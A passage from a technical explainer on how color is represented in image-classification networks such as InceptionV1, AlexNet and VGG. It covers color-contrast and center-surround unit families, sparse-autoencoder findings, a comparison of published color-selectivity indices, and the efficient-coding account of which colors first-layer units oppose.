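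The circuit diagram relies on an approximation. Units in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a get their input through a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a ReLU, then the 5×5 kernel. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together and treated the product as a single set, leaving out the ReLU between them, so the word "roughly" in its NOT–OR formula is justified.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports 9 units in mixed3a that contrast black and white with color. All 9 are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the 9 had been placed at random, the probability of this would be about 2.5 in a billion (32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248), which is below the limit of one in a hundred million that the paper reports. The rest of the branch also leans toward color.

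Kernel size is the obvious alternative explanation, since a larger kernel can compare regions that are further apart. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3b also has a 5×5 branch, at the same scale and with broadly similar features around it, but that branch contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related units and no color units. They suspect a feedback loop during training, in which the early part of a branch forms features the later part can use, and the later part adapts to use the features the early part supplies. The separation of color from achromatic units in AlexNet's two halves looks like the same phenomenon in the first layer.

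The overview suggests that black-and-white detectors let the network recognize grayscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. A later unit responds to black-and-white portraits. Black-and-white detectors are also useful in color photographs. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that combines a general color signal with a black-and-white signal to make units that detect color on one side and gray on the other, at a range of angles. Later units combine those into detectors for a black-and-white center surrounded by color, or the reverse. The first kind would respond to a gray stone on grass, and the second to a ripe orange on a gray table. Neither object has a background of the complementary hue, so a contrast unit of the older kind would respond to it less well.

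### Center-surround and boundary units in mixed3b

In mixed3b, Olah's team found crude head detectors alongside color center-surround units that still seem low-level but have much larger receptive fields than those in conv2d2. The team also found boundary detectors, which resemble edge detectors but combine several cues to the border of an object. One of the most important cues is a change from coarse to fine texture, and another is a change of color.

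The boundary units respond to a color change largely regardless of its direction, so both blue against yellow and yellow against blue activate them. Adding the outputs of a contrast unit and its sign-reversed partner, as in the previous section, would produce this behavior for one pair of hues, and adding more pairs would extend it to any color change.

Olah and colleagues found that line detectors do something similar. Color contrast across the line excites the detector, whatever the hues, and color contrast along the line inhibits it. For instance, a horizontal line detector responds more strongly when the region above the line differs in color from the region below, and less strongly when the color changes from left to right. A study of which units depend on hue would miss these detectors, because they use color contrast without being selective for any particular color.

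### The same pattern in many hues

Many units in a family are near copies of each other with one property changed. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, a term adapted from mathematics, meaning that transforming the image has the same effect as reordering the units. For example, rotating an image of a curve shifts the response from one curve detector to the next.

Hue works the same way. In the rotated axes of the first section, changing hue by a fixed angle is a rotation H of color space around the gray line. If a first-layer unit has weights w at some position, its response to the recolored pixel Hx is w · (Hx) = (Hᵀw) · x. This is the response to the original pixel x of a unit whose weights are rotated by the same angle in the opposite direction. A network with a unit for each such rotation will therefore produce the same set of responses to a recolored image, but in different units.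 In deeper layers, this holds only to the extent that the connections repeat the pattern.

Color center-surround units come in a series of hues. Olah and colleagues found them up to the seventh or eighth layer, which is mixed4b or mixed4c, counting conv2d0 as the first.

Color-contrast units vary in hue and in the angle of the border, and the two aren't independent. Swapping the hues of a unit with blue on the left and yellow on the right has the same effect as rotating it 180 degrees, since both put yellow on the left. In the article's notation, (hue + 180°, orientation) equals (hue, orientation + 180°). With eight hues and eight orientations, each 45 degrees apart, the 64 combinations give only 32 different units. A center-surround unit looks the same at every orientation, so its eight hues give eight units, and swapping the hues of a green center in a purple surround gives a different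 unit that the network has to learn separately.

The weights between two layers of center-surround units also depend on hue. A unit excites the unit of the same hue in the next layer, tends to inhibit units of slightly different hue, and has almost no effect on units of very different hue. In the earliest layers, units instead inhibit those of very different hue. Olah and colleagues explain that the later layers already have opposite colors well separated and still have to distinguish similar ones. If so, the word "opponent" fits these units less well with depth. For example, a later unit for orange might get its strongest inhibition from red and hardly any from blue.

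The researchers chose these units because their weights were easy to read, as they acknowledge. Other units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated connections. Some families are missing a hue or an orientation, and a unit that looks like a copy of another may have slightly different connections. The test for a true family is to transform a stimulus that excites one member and check that the next member responds instead. The researchers ran this test on curve detectors by rotating the stimuli, while the evidence for the hue families is the feature visualizations and the weights.

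### Color features spread over several units

All of this assumes that one unit does one job. Some units respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is superposition: a layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a pattern spread over many units, and each unit takes part in several patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these patterns. It takes the vector x of all unit outputs at one image position and approximates it as

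x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern over the units, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero for any given position, so that a few patterns have to account for what is there.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the same five layers that Olah's team had sorted by hand. The conv2d1 autoencoder had 256 features, four for each of the layer's 64 units. Olah's team had left unit 44 of that layer uncategorized, but the autoencoder splits it into brightness gradients at various orientations, complex Gabor filters and color contrast. So at least part of the network's color-contrast signal runs through a unit that is on no list of color units. Conversely, a unit classified as color contrast may also carry achromatic information.

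It is hard to tell how much this changes the count of color units, because Gorton presents examples without tallying the features by type and calls the work a very early report. The number of features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton looked most closely at a mixed3b unit that responds to curves in two directions. For this unit, the autoencoder kept one feature for the double curve as well as two for the single curves. When Gorton raised the penalty on active features, the double-curve feature shrank and the other two grew.

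The original autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b were also trained on the wrong branches for finding color features. To save computation, Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a, which contains none of the nine black-and-white units that Voss and colleagues located, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where they saw no color units. Gorton later trained on all of mixed3b and found that many features spread across branches. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, and a disproportionate number of these were curve detectors.

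In later layers, color features appear in a different branch. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the full layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, keeping only the 32 strongest features at each position. In mixed4d, the ninth layer, the color features rely mostly on units in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov concludes that features of one kind tend to appear in branches with the same kernel size throughout the network. The animal features in the 5×5 branches support this, but the color features don't if mixed3a is included. The two results may concern different things, since a unit that contrasts gray with color at a border has to compare positions, while a feature that only detects the color of a region can be computed with a 1×1 kernel.

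Both studies sampled activations in a way that could affect color features in particular. Because backgrounds produce small activations and make up most of a photograph, Gorton sampled positions with a probability that rose with activation size, and Bozoukov took the ten largest activations in each image. However, single-opponent features would be easiest to see in plain areas such as sky and painted walls. Neither study tests whether the sampling makes these features harder to find, but it would be surprising if it didn't.

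### Are the families natural kinds?

Olah's team calls its families ad hoc. It suspects that some are "real" and says that others are categories of convenience or ones in which it has low confidence. In the overview, the team compares the exercise to Mendeleev's sorting of the elements, which proved valuable before there was a theory to justify the order. The team leaves open whether low-level visual features have a similar underlying order or whether the families are only a taxonomy that people find helpful. In a talk the same year, it estimated its coverage of early vision at about 80%.

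There is good reason to think the color-contrast family is a real category, at least in the first layer, because it recurs in many networks. The nine black-and-white units are also concentrated in one small branch, so a grouping that people made largely from pictures matches the network's wiring. This concentration is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than that probability suggests. The team used the incoming weights when it assigned labels, and units in one branch have similar-looking weights.

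Olah and colleagues also tested a prediction by training a rough relative of InceptionV1 in which half the units had to exist in 16 rotated copies. The network classified images "abysmally" but still learned recognizable versions of the curve, boundary, divot and fur families. This is good evidence for families related by rotation, but much weaker evidence about color, because the design did not tie hues together.

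In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) later looked for feature families without sorting them by hand. Gorton fed InceptionV1 each photograph in 32 versions, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and trained a modified autoencoder to predict the mixed3b activations for all 32 from the untransformed image alone. Two features count as similar if they match under any of the rotations or flips, so curve detectors at different angles match. Plotted by this measure, the features formed distinct clusters that largely correspond to the families Olah's team had proposed, while an ordinary autoencoder's features were not clearly separated.

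The color families haven't been tested in the equivalent way. Under rotations alone, a unit with blue on the left and yellow on the right matches one with the colors swapped, because a half turn converts one into the other. It doesn't match a red and cyan unit at any angle. Rotations alone therefore can't show whether the color-contrast units form one family or a separate family for each pair of hues. Answering that would take a crosscoder trained on hue-shifted copies of the photographs. Gorton mentions hue rotation as a possible extension.

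## How the color selectivity of a unit is measured

Olah's team sorted InceptionV1's units by eye. Comparing many networks requires a rule that a program can apply to every unit, and researchers published at least six such rules between 2017 and 2021. Their results differ widely. One rule classifies about half of the 96 units in AlexNet's first layer as color units, while another classifies 6 of them that way.

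### Reading first-layer weights as color directions

Measuring the color selectivity of a first-layer unit requires no test images, because the unit's weights determine its response to every color. Flachot used this method on 35 copies of AlexNet, one published and 34 trained for the purpose.

Flachot first replaces red, green and blue with the principal components of the training photographs' pixel colors, which are three perpendicular directions ordered by how much the colors vary along them. Two angles then describe each kernel's preferred color direction. The azimuth gives the hue. The elevation gives the tilt out of the plane of pure color, so a kernel at 0 degrees responds only to color and a kernel at 90 degrees responds only to light and dark. An elevation cutoff of 45 degrees split the kernels into two groups of about the same size.

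On the simpler axes that put D at 35 degrees, filters B and C both have an elevation of 0. The angle doesn't distinguish a detector of plain color from a detector of color edges, because it doesn't depend on where in the patch the weights lie.

An angle also depends on the scale of the axes. Photographs vary more in lightness than in color. If lightness varies three times as much, rescaling the axes so that photographs vary equally along each one raises D's elevation from 35 to 65 degrees, which makes D a luminance kernel. The 35-degree angle describes D's weights, and the 65-degree angle is closer to what drives D on photographs. B and C stay at zero either way.

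This method works only for the first layer, since deeper units have no weights on the image itself. For the other layers of AlexNet, *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* used colored disks on a gray background. Units in late layers responded much more weakly to the disks than units in early layers, presumably because they need more complex shapes to respond strongly.

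### Comparing photographs with their gray copies

A more direct test is to remove the color from a set of photographs and see which units change. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), did this with VGG-19 and AlexNet. They used about 3,000 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, which has 20 object classes, and about 15,000 ImageNet photographs from 15 matching classes. For each unit they averaged the output over all positions and all images, once in color and once in grayscale:

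S = (mean output on color images) − (mean output on the gray copies)

A unit counted as color-sensitive if the absolute value of S was more than twice the standard deviation of S within its layer. In VGG-19, about 7.1% of the units in each layer met this criterion, with little variation between layers.

That share is nearly constant mostly because of how the cutoff is defined. If the values of S in a layer follow a bell curve centered on zero, 4.6% of them lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however wide the curve is. Doubling every unit's S would also double the cutoff, so the count would stay the same. For any distribution centered on zero, at most 25% of the values can lie that far out. The count therefore measures whether a few units in a layer are much more sensitive than the rest, not how much of the layer responds to color.

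Averaging also hides some opponent units. Suppose filter B has a bias of 1 and outputs 2 for uniform blue, 0 for uniform yellow and 1 for any gray. On a set of half blue and half yellow images, its average is 1, the same as on the gray copies, so S is zero even though B is perfectly opponent. Without the bias, B outputs 1 for blue and 0 for yellow and gray, and S is 0.5. S is positive in this case only because the ReLU removes the inhibition by yellow, changing B's response from −1 to 0.

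Engilberge and colleagues then measured the hue tuning of the units that passed. They made 100 images of a single color each, spaced evenly around the hue circle at full saturation and brightness, and counted the peaks in each unit's response. Most units had one or two peaks, even in deep layers. A unit in the twelfth convolutional layer responded to nearly every hue except one, and a unit in the first fully connected layer responded to both red and green. Some color-sensitive units did not respond to any of the 100 images, which Engilberge and colleagues attributed to the images' lack of shape and texture. This explanation fits a unit like C, which needs a border between two colors.

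A second problem with the single-color images is that their brightness varies with their hue. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, whose stimuli follow the same hue circle, points this out. A unit that only adds up the three channels would give 1 for red, 2 for yellow, 1 for green and so on, so it would seem tuned to yellow, cyan and magenta even though it ignores hue. To address this, the study repeated its experiment with varying background brightness and distracting patches of light and dark, and the results were similar but not identical.

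Engilberge and colleagues also considered visualization methods from 2014 to 2016, which produce a picture of what excites a unit. They found that the pictures' colors matched the measured hue responses "only spuriously". Olah's team used newer visualizations, but the finding is a reason to check a picture's colors against a tuning curve before naming a unit after those colors.

### Averaging the patches that excite a unit most

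Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, studied VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 units. For each unit, they took up to 100 of the ImageNet patches that it responded to most strongly, using only patches that reached at least 70% of its highest response. They averaged these patches, giving more weight to those that produced stronger responses, and called the resulting small, blurred picture the neuron feature.

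The next step is a principal component analysis of the picture's pixel colors, which finds the line v through color space along which they vary most. Pixels that differ little from patch to patch count for more. The color selectivity index compares v with the intensity axis b, the line of grays:

index = (1/90) · arccos( b · v / (|b| |v|) )

The arccosine is in degrees, so the index ranges from 0, when the picture varies only in lightness, to 1, when it varies only in color. The index uses the acute angle because an axis has no sign.

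Take a picture that is half blue (0, 0, 1) and half yellow (1, 1, 0). Its colors vary along the difference between the two, (1, 1, −1). If the color space is a plain rotation of RGB, the intensity axis is (1, 1, 1), the cosine of the angle is 1/(√3 · √3) = 1/3, the angle is 70.5 degrees and the index is about 0.78. Other two-color pictures work the same way:

| Picture | Axis of variation (R, G, B) | Angle | Index |
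|---|---|---|---|
| White and black | 1, 1, 1 | 0° | 0 |
| Blue and black | 0, 0, 1 | 54.7° | 0.61 |
| Blue and yellow | 1, 1, −1 | 70.5° | 0.78 |
| Blue and dim yellow (½, ½, 0) | ½, ½, −1 | 90° | 1 |

Blue and yellow score below 1 because yellow is lighter than blue. Dimming the yellow until it is as light as the blue raises the score to 1 without changing either hue.

The index is computed from the patches, so it reflects the unit's color preference only indirectly. Filter D, the edge filter in the blue channel, responds equally to the first three pictures in the table, so its index could be 0, 0.61 or 0.78, depending on which of them is common in the photographs. Flachot makes the more general criticism that the method assumes a unit has the same color properties as its average patch, so any color bias in the dataset carries over to the result.

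Averaging also removes color if the patches differ in color. Suppose a unit adds the outputs of C and its sign-reversed partner, and so responds to blue/yellow and yellow/blue edges alike. If its best patches are split evenly between the two, their average is a uniform gray, and the index does not reflect the color contrast in every patch. Rafegas and colleagues intend a low score when the patches differ in color, because the unit is not selective for any particular one. Their index therefore measures preference for a specific color, and units that detect any color boundary, like those in InceptionV1's mixed3b, would score low on it.

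Single-opponent units such as B are hard to score for a different reason. B's ideal patch is uniform blue, and a perfectly uniform patch has no axis of variation if the analysis first subtracts the mean color, as principal component analysis ordinarily does. Any shading in the patch would then determine the axis. If the blue varied only in brightness, the index would be 0.61, below the score of a red and green edge.

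Synthesizing a single image avoids the averaging. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, from 2024, starts from random colors and adjusts them until they excite a unit as much as possible, then computes a color index on the result. In the second to fifth layers of a version of AlexNet with two separate streams, units with a higher index tended to prefer coarser patterns, with correlations between the index and preferred spatial frequency of −0.35 to −0.44. Synthesis avoids the blur and much of the dependence on particular photographs, but it has the same limits as feature visualization.

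### A second index with the same name

Two different quantities go by the name "color selectivity index". Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, describe a version by Rafegas and Vanrell that takes the same top patches, converts each to grayscale and measures how much of the response disappears:

CSI = 1 − (summed response to the gray copies) / (summed response to the color patches)

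The score is 0 if the gray copies excite the unit as much as the original patches do, and 1 if they don't excite it at all. B and C both score 1, since neither responds to gray. With a bias of 1, B's activation is 2 on its best blue patches and 1 on their gray copies, so it scores 0.5. The average difference S is zero for this unit because the yellow images that inhibit B cancel the blue ones that excite it. Restricting the comparison to the best patches avoids that cancellation, but it doesn't show which colors inhibit the unit.

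Filter D's score again depends on its patches. With white/black edges, the score is 0. With blue/black edges, it is 2/3 if the gray conversion averages the three channels, because the gray copy then keeps a third of the blue channel's value.

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues simplified the procedure for the last blocks of VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 by measuring the index at one central, active position of each unit's map. The index at that position differed from the map's average by 0.07. Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, had proposed another index, computed without any photographs from an inverted version of each unit's filter. A share of "color-selective units" from this group's work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which index it is based on.

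### Uniform colors and gray gratings

Harris and colleagues test what inhibits a unit as well as what excites it, which the image-based procedures described so far do not. They compare the unit's responses to uniform colors and gray gratings with its response to a black baseline. The colors are 360 fully saturated hues, one for each whole degree, and the gratings are high-contrast and sinusoidal, with many angles, stripe widths and positions. A unit counts as double-opponent if at least one color excites it and another inhibits it, and the same is true of the gratings.

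To apply the test to filters A to E, suppose each has a bias of 1. This keeps every response at or above zero, so the ReLU doesn't clip any inhibition. The table gives the range of each response relative to black.

| Filter | 360 uniform hues | Gray gratings | Label under the rule | Label from the response to uniform color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 to 1 | spatially opponent | achromatic edge filter |
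| B | −1 to 1 | 0 | hue-opponent | single-opponent |
| C | 0 | 0 | unresponsive to both | double-opponent |
| D | 0 | −1 to 1 | spatially opponent | edge filter in one channel |
| E | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | double-opponent | single-opponent |

These labels are deduced from the published definitions, not from experiments. Only E is labeled double-opponent, although a physiologist would call a cell like it single-opponent because uniform blue gives it its largest possible response.

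The mismatch goes beyond E. Every unit that the rule labels double-opponent responds to at least one uniform color, because a unit must do so to pass the hue test. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* gives the physiologists' definition but bases its test on one interpretation of it, that double-opponent cells are both spatially and spectrally opponent.

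Errors of 0.01 in the weights can change C's label. If C's left red weight rises by 0.01, C responds slightly to red and to gray on the left but never falls below the baseline, so it is non-opponent on both tests. If its right green weight also falls by 0.01, C's response is 0.01 to uniform red and −0.01 to uniform green, and it has small responses of both signs to the gratings. C is now double-opponent, although its response to a blue/yellow edge is still 2. Harris and colleagues left out a tolerance because units respond on different scales, and a fixed one would affect some units far more than others. A tolerance set as a fraction of each unit's largest response would avoid this, but that response would have to be measured with stimuli that include colored edges.

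The procedure has the advantage of being fully automatic and needing little computation. Harris and colleagues ran it on most of the 2,490 small networks they trained and found that a narrow layer near the input makes opponent units more common. They add that deeper units respond in highly nonlinear ways, and that readers should interpret those units' labels only in the context of the test.

### Recoloring parts of a photograph

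Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, designed a test for the deep units that respond poorly to disks, uniform fields and gratings. For each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they searched the 1.2 million ImageNet training images for the patch that excited it most. They divided the patch into segments by clustering pixels of similar color with k-means. They then changed the hue and chroma of one segment at a time, without changing the pattern of light and dark, and recorded the unit's response. This gave a color tuning curve for each segment, measured with the unit's preferred shape in place.

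Unit C gives a response of 2 to a patch that is blue on the left and yellow on the right. Changing the blue half to a gray of the same lightness lowers the response to 1, and changing it to an equally light yellow lowers it to 0.5. The yellow right half keeps the unit active, so the inhibition is still visible after the ReLU. The drop from 1 to 0.5 also distinguishes C from the earlier second-layer unit that adds a blue detector on the left to a yellow detector on the right. That unit gives 2, 1 and 1 for the same three images, because yellow on the left doesn't inhibit it.

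The test's result depends heavily on the single patch it starts from. Uniform blue and a white/black edge excite E equally, but only a test that starts from uniform blue would show that blue excites E and yellow inhibits it. A test that starts from the edge would show almost nothing, because pure white and pure black can't take on a hue without a change in lightness. If a unit responds to several unrelated patterns, the test also gives a tuning curve for only one of them.

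Since the stimuli are photographs, researchers can also use the recolored images to test recognition. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that the networks classified the images best in the colors that the units responded to most.

### Matching units to color names

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, test whether a unit is active where people see a given concept. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, and gives every pixel one of eleven common color names. For each unit, they find the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions exceed. They enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the regions above that level. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the marked regions and the concept's regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts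 as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, and it is labeled with its highest-scoring concept.

This definition caps the score a unit can get for a color. The marked regions cover about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a color covers a share f of all pixels, even a unit that marks only that color can score at most 0.005/f. A unit can therefore score above 0.04 only for colors that cover less than 12.5% of the pixels. A perfect detector for a color that covers a fifth of the pixels would score 0.025 and fail.

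The scores MIT CSAIL published for the first layer of ImageNet-trained AlexNet fit this pattern. Thirteen of the 96 units pass, and six of those have color labels: three red, one yellow, one purple and one blue. The best white unit scores 0.03 and the only black one 0.02. White and black are presumably common in photographs, so these low scores may reflect the ceiling on the score rather than how selective the units are.

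*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the opposite criticism, calling the 0.04 cutoff surprisingly low and the choice unexplained. It notes that only a small share of units pass even so, and that the method doesn't test whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using the counts to compare networks, but not to estimate how many units process color.

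In the first layer, the list of concepts matters more than the cutoff. The list has "blue" and "yellow" but nothing like "blue next to yellow", so no label fits a color-contrast unit. People who looked at the image patches that most activated first-layer units in an AlexNet trained on scenes accepted 37% of the method's labels as descriptive, compared with 82% of labels written by people. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71% and 91%.

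In *NM-Hebb*, Miličević and Grbić (2025) applied the same method to the 512 filters in the last block of ResNet-18. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, no filter qualified as color-selective, and the highest color score was below 0.02. With TinyImageNet, the highest scores were about 0.04, below their cutoff of 0.05, which is stricter than the original. They attribute the result partly to the limited range of colors in CIFAR.

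### Why the counts disagree

The published shares look irreconcilable side by side:

| Test | Network | Layer | Color units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | AlexNet | first | about half |
| Color names, IoU above 0.04 | AlexNet | first | 6 of 96 |
| Color minus gray, two standard deviations | VGG-19 | every layer | about 7% |
| Color axis of the average patch | VGG-M | first | 40% |
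| Color axis of the average patch | VGG-M | second | 30% |
| Color axis of the average patch | VGG-M | third to fifth | about 20% |
| Color names, IoU of at least 0.05 | ResNet-18 (CIFAR) | last block | 0 of 512 |

The first two rows share an architecture, a layer and a training set, so the difference has to come almost entirely from the test. The cutoff explains only a little of it, since removing the cutoff raises the number of first-layer units whose best label is a color from 6 to 10, still far from half. Most of the difference comes from which units each test counts. The weights test includes every unit whose color direction lies near the color plane, whether it responds to a uniform color or an edge. The naming test includes only units that are most active inside regions of one named color, and only if no texture, object or scene fits better. It therefore leaves out a first-layer unit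 labeled "sky" that may well be a blue detector.

Depth has a clear effect in the VGG-M rows. Rafegas and colleagues used the same network, photographs and index for every layer, and the share halved from the first layer to the deeper ones. VGG-19's flat 7% doesn't contradict this, because a cutoff relative to each layer's spread would hide such a decline. The zero for ResNet-18 may not generalize to other CIFAR-trained networks, partly because it comes from the last block. Harris and colleagues found many hue-opponent units in the early layers of small networks trained on CIFAR-10.

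Flachot attributes the low share in VGG-19, reported in the thesis as under 15% in every layer, to the photographs. Color does little to identify the test classes, such as planes and sheep, whereas Rafegas's group used a representative sample of ImageNet. More colorful photographs might well produce larger values of S, but the cutoff would rise with them. As long as S stayed centered on zero, no choice of photographs could have produced a 40% share under that rule, so the threshold is the better explanation. The clearest evidence that the dataset matters is that ResNet-18's best color score rose from below 0.02 to about 0.04 with TinyImageNet. However, the training images also grew from 32 to 64 pixels a side and the number of classes changed, so color isn't the only difference.

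Estimates of the share of color-sensitive units in VGG-M differ even within one research group. Flachot cites a 2018 study by Rafegas and Vanrell that found 32% on average, but the shares in the table come to about 22% of all convolutional units. The 2018 study may have used the other index or a different cutoff, or averaged over layers. Averaging the table's shares over layers would give 26%.

### Which procedure suits which question

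For the first layer, the weights are the best evidence of color selectivity because they completely specify a unit's response, whereas tests with images only sample it. The analysis has to keep both the spatial pattern and the color direction of the weights to distinguish a unit that prefers blue patches from one that prefers blue–yellow edges.

In deeper layers, the right test depends on what a researcher means by a color unit. The ratio between a unit's responses to color patches and to their gray copies is a good way to find units whose strongest responses depend on color, and it requires no assumption about which colors matter. It doesn't establish opponency, which requires a baseline and a color that inhibits the unit. Uniform hues can test for opponency in units that respond to plain color, but units like C would also need colored edges of equal lightness. Recoloring the patch that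 activates a unit most is the most informative test for units that need a particular shape, but it requires searching the whole dataset. Network Dissection is more useful for ranking networks than for counting color units.

All of these procedures examine one unit at a time, which makes sense only if individual units are meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this in an AlexNet trained on scenes by replacing the 256 units of its fifth layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual units are therefore better than random mixtures for finding concepts, but this doesn't rule out color features spread over several units, like those Gorton found with autoencoders.

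The number of color units is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on color. Removing the color from the test images measures this directly. When Rafegas and colleagues did this with a subset of ImageNet, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%, although only about a fifth of the units in its deeper layers counted as color-selective.

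## Which colors first-layer units oppose

A first-layer unit could oppose any hue to its opposite, such as orange to sky blue or lime to violet, but some pairs appear more often than others in trained networks. One explanation attributes the common pairs to the statistics of photographs, and the other to the red, green and blue channels in which image files store color.

### The efficient-coding argument

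The statistical explanation comes from neuroscience. As Simoncelli and Olshausen recount, Attneave in 1954 and Barlow in 1961 proposed that information theory could link the statistics of an animal's surroundings to the responses of its sensory neurons. On this view, a good code doesn't spend several neurons on the same information. For color, the argument has three premises:

1. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a natural image are strongly correlated.
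2. A system with few units wastes capacity if several of them report nearly the same number, so it gains by removing the correlation.
3. The uncorrelated axes of natural colors are one light–dark axis and two axes that each oppose a pair of colors.

If all three hold, an efficient first layer should contain achromatic units and two kinds of color-opponent unit.

A small example shows how the axes arise. Suppose each channel has a variance of 1, and the channels have these covariances:

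| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Green | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Blue | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The uncorrelated axes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions that it stretches without turning. The amount of stretch, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the colors along that axis. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1), for instance, gives (1 − 0.8, 0.9 − 0.9, 0.8 − 1) = (0.2, 0, −0.2), so red against blue is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.2. The full set is:

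| Axis | Weights (R, G, B) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light–dark | 0.57, 0.59, 0.57 | 2.73 | 91% |
| Red against blue | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Green against magenta | −0.42, 0.81, −0.42 | 0.07 | 2% |

"Red against blue" refers to the weights on the color channels. The colors at the two ends of this axis are orange and azure, a sky blue, because moving along it from mid-gray leaves the green channel at half its maximum.

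If the values follow a bell curve, the gain in the second premise is about 2.4 bits per pixel. Separate codes for red, green and blue need that many more bits than separate codes for the three new axes at the same precision. The figure is ½ log₂(1/0.036), where 0.036 is the determinant of the matrix. The new axes are also better when only two numbers per pixel can be kept. Dropping the blue channel and estimating it from red and green gives an average squared error of 0.19, while dropping the green–magenta axis gives an error of 0.07.

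Real photographs come very close to this example. ChainerCV, a computer vision library, includes the principal components of ImageNet's pixel colors. Their variances are 0.2175, 0.0188 and 0.0045, or about 90%, 8% and 2% of the total. The red, green and blue weights are (0.72, 0.00, −0.69) for the second component and (0.40, −0.81, 0.42) for the third. These values imply correlations of about 0.90 between red and green, 0.90 between green and blue, and 0.77 between red and blue.

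### Decorrelation alone doesn't choose the colors

The third premise is the weakest. Any strong positive correlation among the channels produces the light–dark axis, but the two color axes depend on red and blue being slightly less correlated than the other pairs. If all three correlations were equal, the two smaller eigenvalues would be equal, and any pair of perpendicular hue axes would be as good as any other.

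Even with unequal correlations, the axes are unique only if they have to be perpendicular. Without that condition, many other sets of units also have uncorrelated outputs. Taking the inverse square root of the example matrix gives one such set:

| Unit | Weights (R, G, B) | Roughly opposes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, −1.1, −0.2 | red and cyan |
| Second | −1.1, 2.7, −1.1 | green and magenta |
| Third | −0.2, −1.1, 2.0 | blue and yellow |

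These three units have uncorrelated outputs, each with a variance of 1. None is a light–dark unit, although each responds weakly to gray. They satisfy the first two premises as well as the principal components do, but they oppose different colors.

Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, warn that linear decorrelation in general has a continuum of solutions, and that anyone using principal components needs a reason to exclude the others. Their reason was that they worked with logarithms of the signals, where distances correspond to percentage changes in light.

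One study measured the full light spectrum at 196,608 pixels in 12 foliage-dominated scenes and computed the responses of the three human cone types. The first principal axis of these responses added all three signals. The second opposed the short-wavelength cones to the other two types, and the third opposed the long- and medium-wavelength cones to each other. The standard deviations along these axes had a ratio of about 47 to 9.8 to 1, respectively.

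To test how much of this came from the scenes, Ruderman and colleagues replaced the natural spectra with artificial ones that were flat on average and varied independently at every wavelength. Only the overlap between the cones' sensitivities could then make their signals correlate. The three axes were much the same. The scenes mainly affected how much the signals varied along each axis. With artificial spectra, the two largest standard deviations were nearly equal. If the same holds for image files, the "statistics of photographs" partly reflect the three channels themselves, so the two explanations for the opposed colors overlap.

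Ruderman and colleagues also analyzed patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which are closer to what a first-layer kernel receives. The method allowed an axis to mix the three color directions, but each of the 27 axes was almost entirely one color direction multiplied by a spatial pattern. A layer that followed these axes would consist of separable kernels, like filters A and C. However, they decline to treat their axes as predictions of how neurons should respond, and the same caution applies to kernels.

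### Two axes in 35 AlexNets

*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* reports the most direct test of the two-axis prediction in a classifier. Flachot and Gegenfurtner described kernels by the principal components of the training photographs because a network that decorrelates its input should have kernels aligned with those components. Their 35 AlexNets have 3,360 first-layer kernels in total, 96 in each network. The azimuth, which gives a kernel's hue, clusters around two perpendicular axes, one at 0 and 180 degrees and the other at 90 and 270 degrees. These axes are the two color components of the photographs, which run from orange to azure and from green to magenta according to ChainerCV's figures.

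Flachot describes the distribution as broad, and the two axes are visible only when all 35 networks are considered together. The kernels in any one network cover a wide range of hues, and sampling noise could be hiding the axes. About half the kernels count as color kernels, or some 48 per network. Dividing the hue circle into 12 equal parts would put an average of 4 in each, give or take 2, so a part with 6 would be unremarkable. With all 35 networks, the average is 140, give or take 11, and the same 50% excess would stand out by about six standard deviations. The preference for the two axes is real but mild, and it is a poor guide to the hue of any given kernel.

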